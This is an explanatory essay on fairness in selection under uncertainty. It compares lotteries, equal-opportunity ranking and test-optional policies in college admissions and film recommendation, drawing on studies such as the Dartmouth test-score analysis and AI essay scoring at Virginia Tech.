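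Full fairness lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point. With other amounts of data, priors and position weights, the drop was at most 2%. Singh and colleagues note that the industry would consider a 2% drop quite substantial, though not catastrophic. The loss is small partly because uncertainty already lowers the quality of the ranking by expected merit. If the evidence barely distinguishes two films, swapping them lowers NDCG only slightly on average.

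They also ran a field trial at KDD 2020, a data-mining conference held online that year. Their system recommended papers to participants, and they randomly assigned each participant either a list sorted by estimated relevance or one produced by posterior sampling. Of the 923 people who signed up, 213 used the sorted lists and 248 used the sampled ones.

Posterior sampling spread attention more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same exposure, fell from 0.330 to 0.300, and the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure roughly halved. No difference in how people used the system was statistically significant:

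| Average per user | Sorted lists | Sampled lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of recommendations viewed | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Abstracts read | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Papers added to calendar | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| PDFs read | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks added | 0.32 | 0.61 |

People with sampled lists read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, but added almost twice as many bookmarks. The sample was too small to tell whether these differences were real or due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that fairness came without a loss of usefulness.

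The posterior was also partly a modelling choice. Singh and colleagues assumed that every paper was relevant to somebody, because reviewers had accepted it, so they gave a wider distribution to papers with low scores for every user. This assumption determined how much the lists were shuffled.

### When fairness is expensive

The loss is small when the rule shuffles candidates with similar expected merit. Singh and colleagues give an example in which expected merits differ widely and the loss is large. A job portal recommends one person for a post. In the majority group, one candidate has a merit of 1 and the rest have 0, and the portal can identify the good one from experience. In an underrepresented group of *n* people, one has a merit of 1 + ε and the rest have 0, but the portal can't tell them apart.

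When *n* = 100 and ε = 0.01, a portal that maximizes expected merit recommends the known majority candidate and achieves an expected merit of 1. A fully fair portal must recommend each of the 100 other people with probability 1/100, since each is the best with that probability, and its expected merit is 1.01/100, or about 0.01. It never recommends the majority candidate, because one of the others is certain to be slightly better. At φ = 0.5, the expected merit is about 0.505.

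Without the fairness condition, the excellent minority candidate suffers almost all the harm caused by the portal's lack of information. The condition shifts some of that harm to the portal and the employer, who end up with somebody unsuitable 99 times out of 100. The good majority candidate also loses out.

The argument for imposing this loss is that it gives the portal a reason to learn more about the minority group. Finding the best candidate in that group would raise an unrestricted portal's result by only 0.01, but would raise a fair portal's from 0.01 to 1.01. Singh and colleagues haven't proved that fairness always strengthens this incentive.

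The example is so extreme because φ-fairness counts a lead of 0.01 as much as a lead of 1. For the same reason, a funding agency could give a project with a 1% chance of a huge breakthrough only a 1% chance of funding when it competes with a reliable one. Singh and colleagues reply that an agency that wants breakthroughs should define merit as the probability of producing one.

### Groups whose merit is harder to estimate

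*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) describes the same danger for any scarce resource. If an algorithm can identify the neediest members of one group more reliably than those of others, that group may get almost all of the resource. Rastogi and Joachims propose a remedy in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2024) for cases where an algorithm decides whose files people read first and the readers make the final decision.

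In their admissions example, 12,000 people apply for 500 places. A model estimates each applicant's probability of being qualified, meaning that staff would admit them after reading their file. In the majority group, it gives 1,000 people a probability of 0.9 and 9,000 people 0.01. It has less information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives all of them 0.1. The probabilities are correct on average within each group, so about 990 majority and 200 minority applicants are qualified. If staff read the files in order of probability, they fill the class before they open any minority applicant's file.

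Equal-opportunity ranking requires that, wherever the readers stop, they have seen the same expected share of each group's qualified applicants:

$$\frac{\text{qualified in group }A\text{ seen so far}}{\text{qualified in group }A}=\frac{\text{qualified in group }B\text{ seen so far}}{\text{qualified in group }B}$$

The algorithm sorts each group by probability and compares the people at the top of the two lists. It picks the one who would leave the two shares closer together, then repeats. The shares can't match exactly after every file, but by Rastogi and Joachims' bound, they differ by at most 0.07 percentage points in this example.

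The table shows what different reading orders would achieve if staff read 500 files. Posterior sampling here means randomly labelling each applicant as qualified or not, using the model's probability that they are qualified, and then reading the files of those labelled qualified first, in random order.

| Order of reading | Qualified applicants found | Share of majority's qualified | Share of minority's qualified |
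|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 450 | 45% | 0% |
| Posterior sampling | 349 | 34% | 4% |
| Equal-opportunity ranking | 192 | 16% | 16% |
| Random | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Posterior sampling gives minority applicants about 84 of the 500 readings, which matches their share of the qualified applicants. But the model can't distinguish qualified minority applicants from unqualified ones, so only about eight of those 84 files belong to qualified applicants. Equal-opportunity ranking compensates by having staff read about 323 minority files. Because of the model's uncertainty, staff would have to read about 1,300 files instead of 556 to find 500 qualified applicants.

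In Rastogi and Joachims' simulations, the loss of effectiveness was smaller. When the model knew much more about one group, the gap between the two groups' shares, summed over all positions in the ranking, was 1.1 for equal-opportunity ranking, 11.8 for posterior sampling and 15.4 for sorting by probability. The methods scored 10.4, 7.7 and 12.1, respectively, on how much better than random they were at finding suitable candidates. When the model knew both groups well, equal-opportunity ranking found suitable candidates almost as effectively as sorting by probability.

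The method also kept the groups' shares close in tests on US census data, where the model had to learn the probability that a person's income was above $50,000. In an audit of Amazon search results, the logged rankings were further from equal shares than the alternative ranking, possibly in favour of Amazon's own brands. Rastogi and Joachims don't consider this conclusive, because Amazon may use information their model lacked, such as star ratings.

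The guarantee covers only groups. Of the 9,000 majority applicants with a 0.01 probability of being qualified, about 90 are qualified, but none of their applications are read. Equally qualified applicants with a probability of 0.9 have a good chance of having theirs read. Rastogi and Joachims acknowledge that their method doesn't improve fairness within groups. They also assume that readers always recognize a qualified applicant and that the model's probabilities are correct on average for each group. If the model learned from biased past decisions, an equal share of "qualified" applicants may be the wrong target.

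### Is a lottery fair to the person who loses?

Posterior sampling gives two applicants with identical evidence the same chance beforehand, but only one of them gets the place. Singh and colleagues accept that this is a fair objection to using it for one-off decisions. If the same two people compete many times, the wins even out, which may be why lotteries seem more natural for online recommendations than for jobs. Singh and colleagues reply that ranking applicants is often no better. Choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is also close to random, even though the college can cite a rule to justify it.

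According to *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016), the philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When only one person can have a good, he defends a weighted lottery as a substitute, with each person's chance set by the strength of their claim. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) applies this view to algorithms, and adds that decision-makers who all choose the same candidates never learn about the others.

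Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, replies that fairness in the outcome always comes first, and that a lottery can add something only when outcomes are equally fair. On this view, a college could toss a coin between two equal applicants. But it would be harder to justify giving the applicant who scored 0.4 a 13% chance against the one who scored 0.9, because that makes the fairer outcome less likely.

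Broome's argument doesn't directly support φ-fairness either, because the strength of a claim isn't the same as the probability of being the best. The good majority candidate on the job portal has a merit of 1, and so presumably a strong claim, but gets no chance.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that if the decision-maker has a complete and correct probability model, no lottery selects better people on average than the best fixed choice. They defend lotteries for cases where nobody trusts such a model. Suppose two grant proposals compete for one award, and the funder knows only a range for the quality of each. If the ranges overlap, any fixed choice may be the worse proposal, while a coin toss has a 50% chance of picking the better one, whichever it is.

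Their method, MERIT, extends this reasoning to larger pools by maximizing the number of top proposals that the funder can expect to select in the worst case. It also ensures that no proposal is selected over another whose whole range lies above its own. Funders have used lotteries to choose among proposals of similar quality since New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing so in 2013.

Lotteries can still be sensitive to small changes in scores. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), the same three researchers applied MERIT and the Swiss National Science Foundation's method to real review scores and found that changing one review by one point could change a candidate's chance of selection by more than 0.3. Their alternative increases the chance linearly with the score, from certain rejection to certain acceptance. In one example with four candidates and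 two places, the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

For a given limit on how fast a candidate's chance of selection may rise with the score, no other rule selects candidates with a higher total score than this one. It is therefore a good way to meet the observed-data guarantee, but it can conflict with MERIT's protection for clearly better proposals, which requires a hard cutoff when the ranges are very narrow and don't overlap.

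### Value judgements in the posterior

A rule can be perfectly φ-fair and still unfair to a group if the posterior is biased against that group. Singh and colleagues accept this, but argue that every algorithm contains value judgements and that the posterior is a good place to put them. If an admissions officer thinks tutoring inflates wealthy applicants' scores, Singh and colleagues would rather the officer didn't just subtract points, but stated how likely different levels of merit are given a score and a family's wealth, so that others can challenge the assumption.

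Each applicant's chance depends on what the college assumes about how wealth affects scores. Suppose a wealthy and a poorer applicant both score 0.7 and compete for one place, with the same test errors as before. If the college assumes that wealth adds nothing to scores, each has a 0.5 chance. If it assumes that wealth adds 0.2, the poorer applicant's chance is 0.67. If it considers both assumptions equally likely, that chance is 0.59. The college can publish these figures, but it can't tell from the scores alone which one is right.

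Goldberg and colleagues' 2025 paper gives further reasons for doubt. Models of reviewers' errors have done poorly in practice, and decision-makers rarely learn candidates' true quality, so they can't check these models. Ranges avoid some of these assumptions, but somebody still has to choose their width, and wider ranges mean more lotteries.

### Checking a lottery that happens once

If a streaming service claims to show a film first on 30% of page loads, an auditor can watch 1,000 loads and estimate the share to within about three percentage points. A single admission decision gives no such evidence, and Singh and colleagues say it may be impossible to verify afterwards that a one-off decision was random.

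A public draw solves part of this problem. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia study citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot subject to demographic quotas. They draw the final assembly uniformly from a prepared list of possible assemblies, so that people can watch the draw. A college could similarly prepare 1,000 possible classes, put an applicant with a 0.3 chance of admission into 300 of them, and pick one class with numbered balls. Applicants could check beforehand how many of the classes include them.

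The draw would show that the college used the chances it announced, but not that those chances were right. An auditor could test the posterior by taking past applicants whom the model gave a 0.3 probability of being among the best and checking whether about 30% of them were. The college knows how the applicants it admitted turned out, but it would need outside data on those it rejected.

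## Choosing a guarantee in admissions and in recommendation

A college decides on each applicant once, while a film service makes new recommendations every time a subscriber opens the page, so the service can correct a mistake within days. The two settings also differ in why data are missing and in how easily the institution can get more.

| | College admissions | Film recommendation |
|---|---|---|
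| Cost of one mistake | A lost place, possibly a different career | A dull evening |
| Repetition | Usually one decision per applicant | Several decisions a day |
| Appeal | Applicants may want reasons and a review | Most people just scroll on |
| Reasons for missing data | Cost, access, advice and strategy | Viewers rate what they choose to watch |
| Collecting more | Slow, and often at the applicant's expense | Ask a question or show another film |

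### Equal ability, unequal tests

Suppose ability among applicants follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Sami and Tara both have an ability of 1. Sami took a long test with a noise variance of 0.25, and Tara took a short one with a noise variance of 1. The college knows how accurate each test is and ranks applicants by posterior mean, its best estimate of their ability given the score. For a score *x* and a noise variance *v*, this is

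$$\text{posterior mean}=\frac{x}{1+v}$$

The college admits everyone whose posterior mean is at least 0.7. Sami therefore needs a score of 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875, and Tara needs 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Both applicants' scores average 1, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for Sami and 1 for Tara, so Sami has a 60% chance of admission and Tara has a 34% chance.

The college sets the same cutoff for both groups, an expected ability of 0.7, which corresponds to a score of 0.875 on the long test and 1.4 on the short one. This treats applicants correctly according to the evidence in their scores. It still treats them unequally according to their true ability, because two equally able people who take different tests have very different chances of admission before taking them.

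The observed-data guarantee allows the difference between Sami and Tara if its metric compares posterior means, although the college would have to replace the cutoff with a gradual rise in the probability of admission. If the metric compared raw scores, the guarantee would rule out the difference, because both applicants scored 1.2 and only Sami is admitted.

| True ability | Chance with the long test | Chance with the short test |
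|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8% |
| 1 | 60% | 34% |
| 2 | 99% | 73% |

In *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) call the difference between the two chances the individual fairness gap. They prove that a selective college has such a gap whenever one group's files are more informative than another's, even if the groups are equally able and the college corrects perfectly for scores that run too high or too low. In this example, the short test is a disadvantage for anyone with an ability above 0.35. (The formula in the paper's June 2026 version gives 1.05, but this appears to be a sign error, since Tara is already far behind at 1.) The gap peaks at 36 percentage points for an ability of about 1.5 and then shrinks, because exceptional people get in despite the noise.

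Lowering the cutoff for the short test doesn't remove the gap. To give Tara a 60% chance, the college would have to accept short-test scores of 0.75 or higher. People of average ability would then have a 23% chance with the short test and a 4% chance with the long one. The college could also add random noise to Sami's score until both tests were equally inaccurate, but this would make their chances equal by reducing Sami's to 34%.

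### What an optional test promises

Test-optional colleges face an extreme version of this problem, because some files have no test score. During the pandemic, more than 500 American colleges and university systems signed a pledge to "not penalize students for the absence of a standardized test score". Liu and Garg (2021), in *Test-optional Policies*, ask what this pledge could mean when students compete for limited places.

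Latent skill fairness requires that, among students with the same ability and the same other features, such as grades, those who can take the test and those who can't face the same distribution of estimates. This is a before-the-fact version of the true-attribute guarantee. Observable fairness is weaker and compares students who share the other features, whatever their ability.

Suppose grades measure ability with a noise variance of 1. Uma's grades correspond to a reading of 1, and she lives too far from a test centre to take the long test. From her grades alone, the college's best estimate of her ability is 0.5. This is below the cutoff of 0.7, so the college rejects her and everyone else with the same grades and no test score. Students with the same grades who take the long test get in if they score at least 0.8, and 36% of them do.

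Liu and Garg propose a lottery to close this gap. The college works out what scores to expect from someone with Uma's grades, draws one at random, and treats it as Uma's score. The table shows the results for students with these grades.

| Students with Uma's grades | Can take the test | Can't, college uses its best estimate | Can't, college draws a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 0% | 36% |
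| Ability of 1 | 66% | 0% | 36% |
| Ability of 0 | 5% | 0% | 36% |

The random draw achieves observable fairness, as the first row shows, but not latent skill fairness, because a drawn score contains no information about Uma. Liu and Garg prove that no treatment of students like Uma can achieve latent skill fairness as long as the college makes the best use of everybody else's scores. The draw also admits weaker students, with an average ability of 0.5, compared with about 1.1 for those with the same grades who got in through the test.

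### When applicants can hide a score

The lottery works only if the college knows who could have taken the test. If it doesn't, students who did poorly can withhold their scores and pass for students like Uma.

In Liu and Garg's model, students report a score only if it raises the college's estimate of them. The college knows this, so it lowers its estimate of every applicant without a score. Suppose half the students with Uma's grades can take the test. In equilibrium, 39% of that half withhold their scores, and the estimate for an applicant without a score falls from 0.5 to 0.34. If 90% can take the test, it falls to about −0.02. A missing score is more likely to have been withheld when more students have access to the test, so students without access are hurt most when nearly everyone else has it.

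Requiring everyone who takes the test to report the score doesn't solve the problem, because students who expect to do badly then skip the test. Liu and Garg prove that a college that can't tell who had access to the test can achieve either kind of fairness only by ignoring test scores. If the college treated applicants without scores as favorably as those with scores, students with low scores would gain by hiding them. The remaining reported scores would be higher on average, so the college would have to treat applicants without scores even more favorably, and more students would hide theirs, until nobody reported a score.

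If the college does know who had access to the test, all the students who could have taken it end up reporting a score. Among those who withhold their scores, the highest scorers gain by revealing theirs, then the next highest, until everybody reports. Colleges can't observe access directly, but Liu and Garg suggest estimating it from how many of an applicant's schoolmates took the test, or asking applicants to attest that they couldn't take it.

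Real applicants behave strategically. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023) examines applications to 50 major American colleges for entry in autumn 2021. Applicants withheld low scores and disclosed high ones. They also considered their other academic results, the college's selectivity and how hard the pandemic had made it for local peers to take a test. Liu and Garg also cite a study of Bowdoin College, where admitted students who withheld their SAT scores had scored about 120 points lower on average than those who submitted them.

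*Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2023) suggests that social pressure leads colleges to choose to see less information about applicants. In its model, a college is worse off when the public dislikes its decisions, such as rejecting someone with a high score in favour of someone with a low one. The disagreement is smaller if the low score never appears in the file.

### Withheld scores at Dartmouth

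Liu and Garg assume that students know how the college will interpret a score. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) shows what can happen when students don't. The researchers work at Dartmouth, a highly selective college, and had data on all its applicants from two years with a test requirement (about 42,000 people) and two without one (about 57,000).

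In the test-optional years, 46% of applicants (26,000 people) asked the college not to use a score. Sacerdote and colleagues could still see the scores of about 5,000 of them, who had ordered their scores sent when they took the test and later changed their minds. Admissions officers hadn't used these scores, so the researchers could compare these applicants with others who had the same scores and had let the college use them.

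They call applicants less advantaged if they are the first generation in their family to attend college, come from one of the most disadvantaged fifth of American high schools, or live in a neighbourhood with below-median income. For less advantaged applicants with an SAT score of at least 1420 out of 1600, the estimated chance of admission was 2.9% if they withheld the score and 10.2% if they reported it. In a narrower range of scores, the pattern was similar:

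| SAT score of 1450–1490 | Score withheld | Score reported |
|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| First-generation | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| Not first-generation | 2.6% | 3.6% |

Dartmouth judges scores in context, so a 1400 from a small rural school where three-quarters of students score below 1200 counts for more than a 1400 from a famous private school. When Dartmouth required test scores, less advantaged applicants who scored 1400 to 1440 had an 8.0% chance of admission, compared with 3.8% for more advantaged applicants with the same scores. But applicants couldn't see how the college made this adjustment. When reporting was optional, rich and poor applicants with the same score reported it at about the same rate, although the poorer ones had much more to gain.

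Benefits were also larger for applicants from schools that had sent Dartmouth ten or fewer applications in the four years. This fits the example of Sami and Tara. Where the college knows a school well, the transcript is already a fairly accurate measurement, so the score adds less. When Dartmouth brought back its test requirement, the public radio station WFAE (2024) reported that the college's study had found scores helped bring in students from schools that had no record of sending students there.

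The comparison is observational, so applicants who report a 1450 may differ from those who withhold one in ways that admissions officers notice, such as the strength of their essays. The 5,000 visible scores also may not represent the other 21,000. Sacerdote and colleagues weight the visible scores to match the score distribution from the years when tests were required, but the applicant pool had since grown by 35%, and its share of international applicants had risen from 17% to 24%. The size of the estimated effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

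Applicants with scores below 1420, however, did slightly better by withholding them, and Sacerdote and colleagues think that lower-scoring disadvantaged students probably took some of the places that higher-scoring ones missed. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the test measures what the college cares about. At Dartmouth, scores explained 22% of the variation in first-year grades, while high school grades explained 9%, and scores predicted about equally well for richer and poorer students. This is good evidence that the score measures readiness for Dartmouth's courses, but it doesn't show what a student would have achieved at a better school.

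### Requiring the test or dropping it

Requiring a test helps able students from unfamiliar schools but shuts out students who can't take it. Garg and colleagues study this trade-off and cite a finding that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would score that well but take neither test.

To see how the two effects compare, suppose half of a college's potential applicants come from schools it knows well, where a transcript has a noise variance of 0.5. The other half come from schools it hardly knows, where the variance is 4. The test has a variance of 0.25 for everybody, but a third of students at the little-known schools can't take it. The college admits the same number of people either way. For students with an ability of 1, the chances are:

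| | Test required | Test dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known school | 67% | 61% |
| Little-known school, can take the test | 61% | 20% |
| Little-known school, can't take the test | 0% | 20% |

Dropping the test helps the students in the last row and harms everybody else in the table. The share of the class from little-known schools falls from 39% to 31%. Dropping the test would instead raise that share if fewer than about 46% of the students at those schools could take it. Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. In simulations with data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved every measure in some realistic cases and worsened every measure in others.

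Neither policy satisfies the true-attribute guarantee. A college comes much closer if it brings the test to the students in the last row, because their chance then rises towards 61%.

### AI readers

Software now produces part of the record. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026), admissions offices across the United States are turning to AI for help with essays and transcripts. In the best-documented case, Virginia Tech had 57,622 applicants for 7,000 places in one recent year, each with four short essays, and two people scored every essay. As Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, an AI model trained on past essays and the scoring guide has replaced one of the two. A second person reads the essay if the model's score and the human reader's differ by more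 than two points on a 12-point scale. The university expected to save at least 8,000 hours of reading.

Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment there, argues that the AI doesn't get tired or have a bad day. That is an advantage for the observed-data guarantee, since similar essays no longer get different scores because a reader was tired. But consistent scores can still be inaccurate. Two people's independent mistakes partly cancel out, while a model that undervalues a style of writing does so in every essay written that way. If it scored such essays two points too low and the human reader scored them correctly, the rule would never trigger a reading by a second person.

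Other colleges use AI to add information. At Caltech, applicants who submit research projects discuss them on video with a chatbot, and faculty members review the recording. Stony Brook has tested tools that alert admissions officers to relevant circumstances, such as an illness or a death in the family. Georgia Tech has tested a tool to find low-income applicants who are eligible for federal grants but may not know it. These tools could reduce the gap between applicants' records and their true attributes if they work equally well for everyone.

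Essays may be getting less informative. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) describes a review of tens of thousands of essays at a selective college. The review found that the essays' language became more alike after AI tools arrived in 2022. When applicants with different true attributes send similar essays, the observed-data guarantee pushes the college to treat them alike.

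Outside scrutiny of college admissions is growing. In September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which does audits for Congress, for information on colleges' use of AI in admissions and scholarships. *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the committee cited worries among applicants and parents. Harmeet Dhillon, the Justice Department's former civil rights chief, said the department is exploring AI for analysing the admissions data that dozens of universities send it each quarter (*Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Investigators who have only files and decisions can check the observed-data guarantee but not the true-attribute guarantee.

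### Ratings that viewers choose to give

In recommendation, a missing rating usually means that someone never watched the film or didn't bother to rate it. Neither happens at random, because people mostly watch what they expect to like.

Suppose a viewer would like 20% of a service's films, and rates 10% of the films they would like but only 1% of those they wouldn't. If the service has 1,000 films, the viewer rates 20 of the 200 they would like and 8 of the 800 they would dislike. Someone who assumed these 28 ratings were representative would conclude that the viewer likes 71% of all films.

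Even if the viewer rates honestly, this bias affects the matrix estimation that Zhang and colleagues propose, because its accuracy result requires every entry to be equally likely to be filled in. If a like counts as 1 and a dislike as −1, the viewer's true average is −0.6. Filling blanks with zeros and dividing by the density, as singular value thresholding does, gives an average of +0.43, which has the wrong sign.

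The blanks contain information. In the example, the viewer would like 18.5% of the unrated films, compared with 20% of all films, so a single blank reveals very little. A pattern of blanks can reveal a lot. If somebody has rated forty thrillers and no musicals, they probably don't care for musicals. A blank is also stronger evidence if the service has shown the film at the top of the page ten times and the viewer has passed over it each time.

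A service can measure the bias by asking some viewers to rate randomly chosen films. If they like 20% of these, the service can work out that it records one in ten of their likes and one in a hundred of their dislikes. It can then count each recorded like ten times and each dislike a hundred times, which gives 200 likes and 800 dislikes, the correct proportions. This works only if the chances of rating are roughly right and none is zero. A college can't do the same, because it can't make randomly chosen applicants reveal the scores they withheld.

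### Subscribers with few ratings

Vera and Wim both like westerns one standard deviation more than the average subscriber. Vera has rated ten westerns, and Wim has rated one. If each rating has a noise variance of 1, the average of Vera's ten has a noise variance of 0.1. The service puts westerns at the top of the page when its best estimate of a subscriber's taste is at least 0.7 standard deviations above average. Vera has a 77% chance of seeing them there, and Wim has a 34% chance, the same as Tara with the short test.

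The harm is much smaller, because Wim can search for a western, and the service can ask him whether he likes them. It can also explore, which means showing a film partly to see how someone reacts. If Wim watches and rates one western a week, after nine weeks he has as many ratings as Vera and the same chance of getting the right page. A subscriber who doesn't care for westerns loses one position on the page each week until the service learns this.

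Repetition alone doesn't correct the mistake, though. A service that shows westerns only to people whose estimates pass 0.7 would show none to two-thirds of newcomers with Wim's taste. It would get no new ratings of westerns from them, so it would have no basis for revising their estimates. Colleges have the same problem with applicants they reject, but a service can solve it easily by showing an unexpected film now and then.

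The MovieLens tests of fair lotteries suggest that some randomness is also acceptable in recommendations, though the KDD trial was inconclusive. The stakes are higher for filmmakers and musicians whose income depends on being recommended, and a service that recommends jobs or loans is more like a college than a film service.

### What each guarantee costs

The costs fall on different people in the two settings:

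| | Cost to the institution | Cost to the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, observed-data guarantee | It must publish a metric, give up hard cutoffs and sometimes ignore a better guess | Able people with thin or noisy files lose places |
| Admissions, true-attribute guarantee | It must pay for better measurement or accept a weaker class | People with strong files lose places to a lottery or a lower bar, and nobody can easily prove a violation |
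| Recommendation, observed-data guarantee | It must treat near-identical histories alike, even when other clues separate them | Newcomers get generic suggestions |
| Recommendation, true-attribute guarantee | It must spend positions on exploration and users' patience on questions | Users see some irrelevant films and reveal more about themselves |

For individual admission decisions, the observed-data guarantee is the better choice. A rejected applicant needs a standard they can invoke with evidence, and a college can't honestly promise equal chances to applicants it can't identify as equals. The metric should account for each measurement's accuracy and source. Otherwise the guarantee would require Dartmouth to treat an SAT score of 1400 from a rural school with few advanced courses like a 1400 from a famous school.

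In admissions, the true-attribute guarantee is still useful for testing the process that produces the files. The college can ask whether equally able students from different schools had similar chances before they applied. If they didn't, the college should change what it measures and who pays for the measurement. Applying the guarantee to each finished decision would mean lotteries like the one for Uma, which give an average student and an excellent one the same chance when their grades are the same.

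The true-attribute guarantee makes more sense for recommendation. Subscribers care whether the recommended films suit them, and few would want to prove that someone with a similar history got a better page. The service can tolerate a loose guarantee at first because it tightens as ratings come in. The observed-data guarantee offers little protection, because most pairs of viewers have rated so few of the same films that the distance between their records mainly reflects what they happened to watch.

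### When more data is the better answer

More data can make the choice between the guarantees less important. If Tara repeats the short test and the college averages the scores, Tara's chance of admission rises:

| Short tests taken | Noise variance of the average | Tara's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 77% |

After four tests, Tara has the same chance as Sami, and the college didn't have to lower anyone's chance with a lottery or added noise. Better measurement also raises the average ability of the class, while lotteries and lower bars make chances more equal but reduce that average. If the college admits the best fifth of a large pool, the average is 0.99 when everybody takes one short test and 1.25 when everybody takes the long one.

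The college doesn't need to give the long test to everyone who has taken the short one. For an applicant whose estimate is 0.6, just below the cutoff, there is a 43% chance that the new score will change the decision. The chance is 11% at an estimate of 0 and under 2% below −0.5, so the college could skip the roughly one-quarter of applicants in that last group and lose very little. A film service can likewise ask only about genres where the answer would change what it shows.

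This depends on who gets the extra measurement. If applicants must pay for it, those who can afford it will have more accurate files, and the gap between Sami and Tara will widen. If the test is voluntary, the college has to explain how it will interpret the result, or applicants will withhold scores that would have helped them, as they did at Dartmouth. It is therefore better for the college to arrange and pay for the test, and to offer it first to applicants from schools it doesn't know.

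More data won't remove an error that every measurement shares, such as the advantage of private tutoring, or settle which kind of ability the college should reward. The college also has to decide by its deadline, even if the records are still sparse. Rejecting everyone like Uma is then hard to defend if their test scores are missing because the test centre was too far away. Filling a few places by Liu and Garg's lottery would at least give these students the same chance as others with the same grades.
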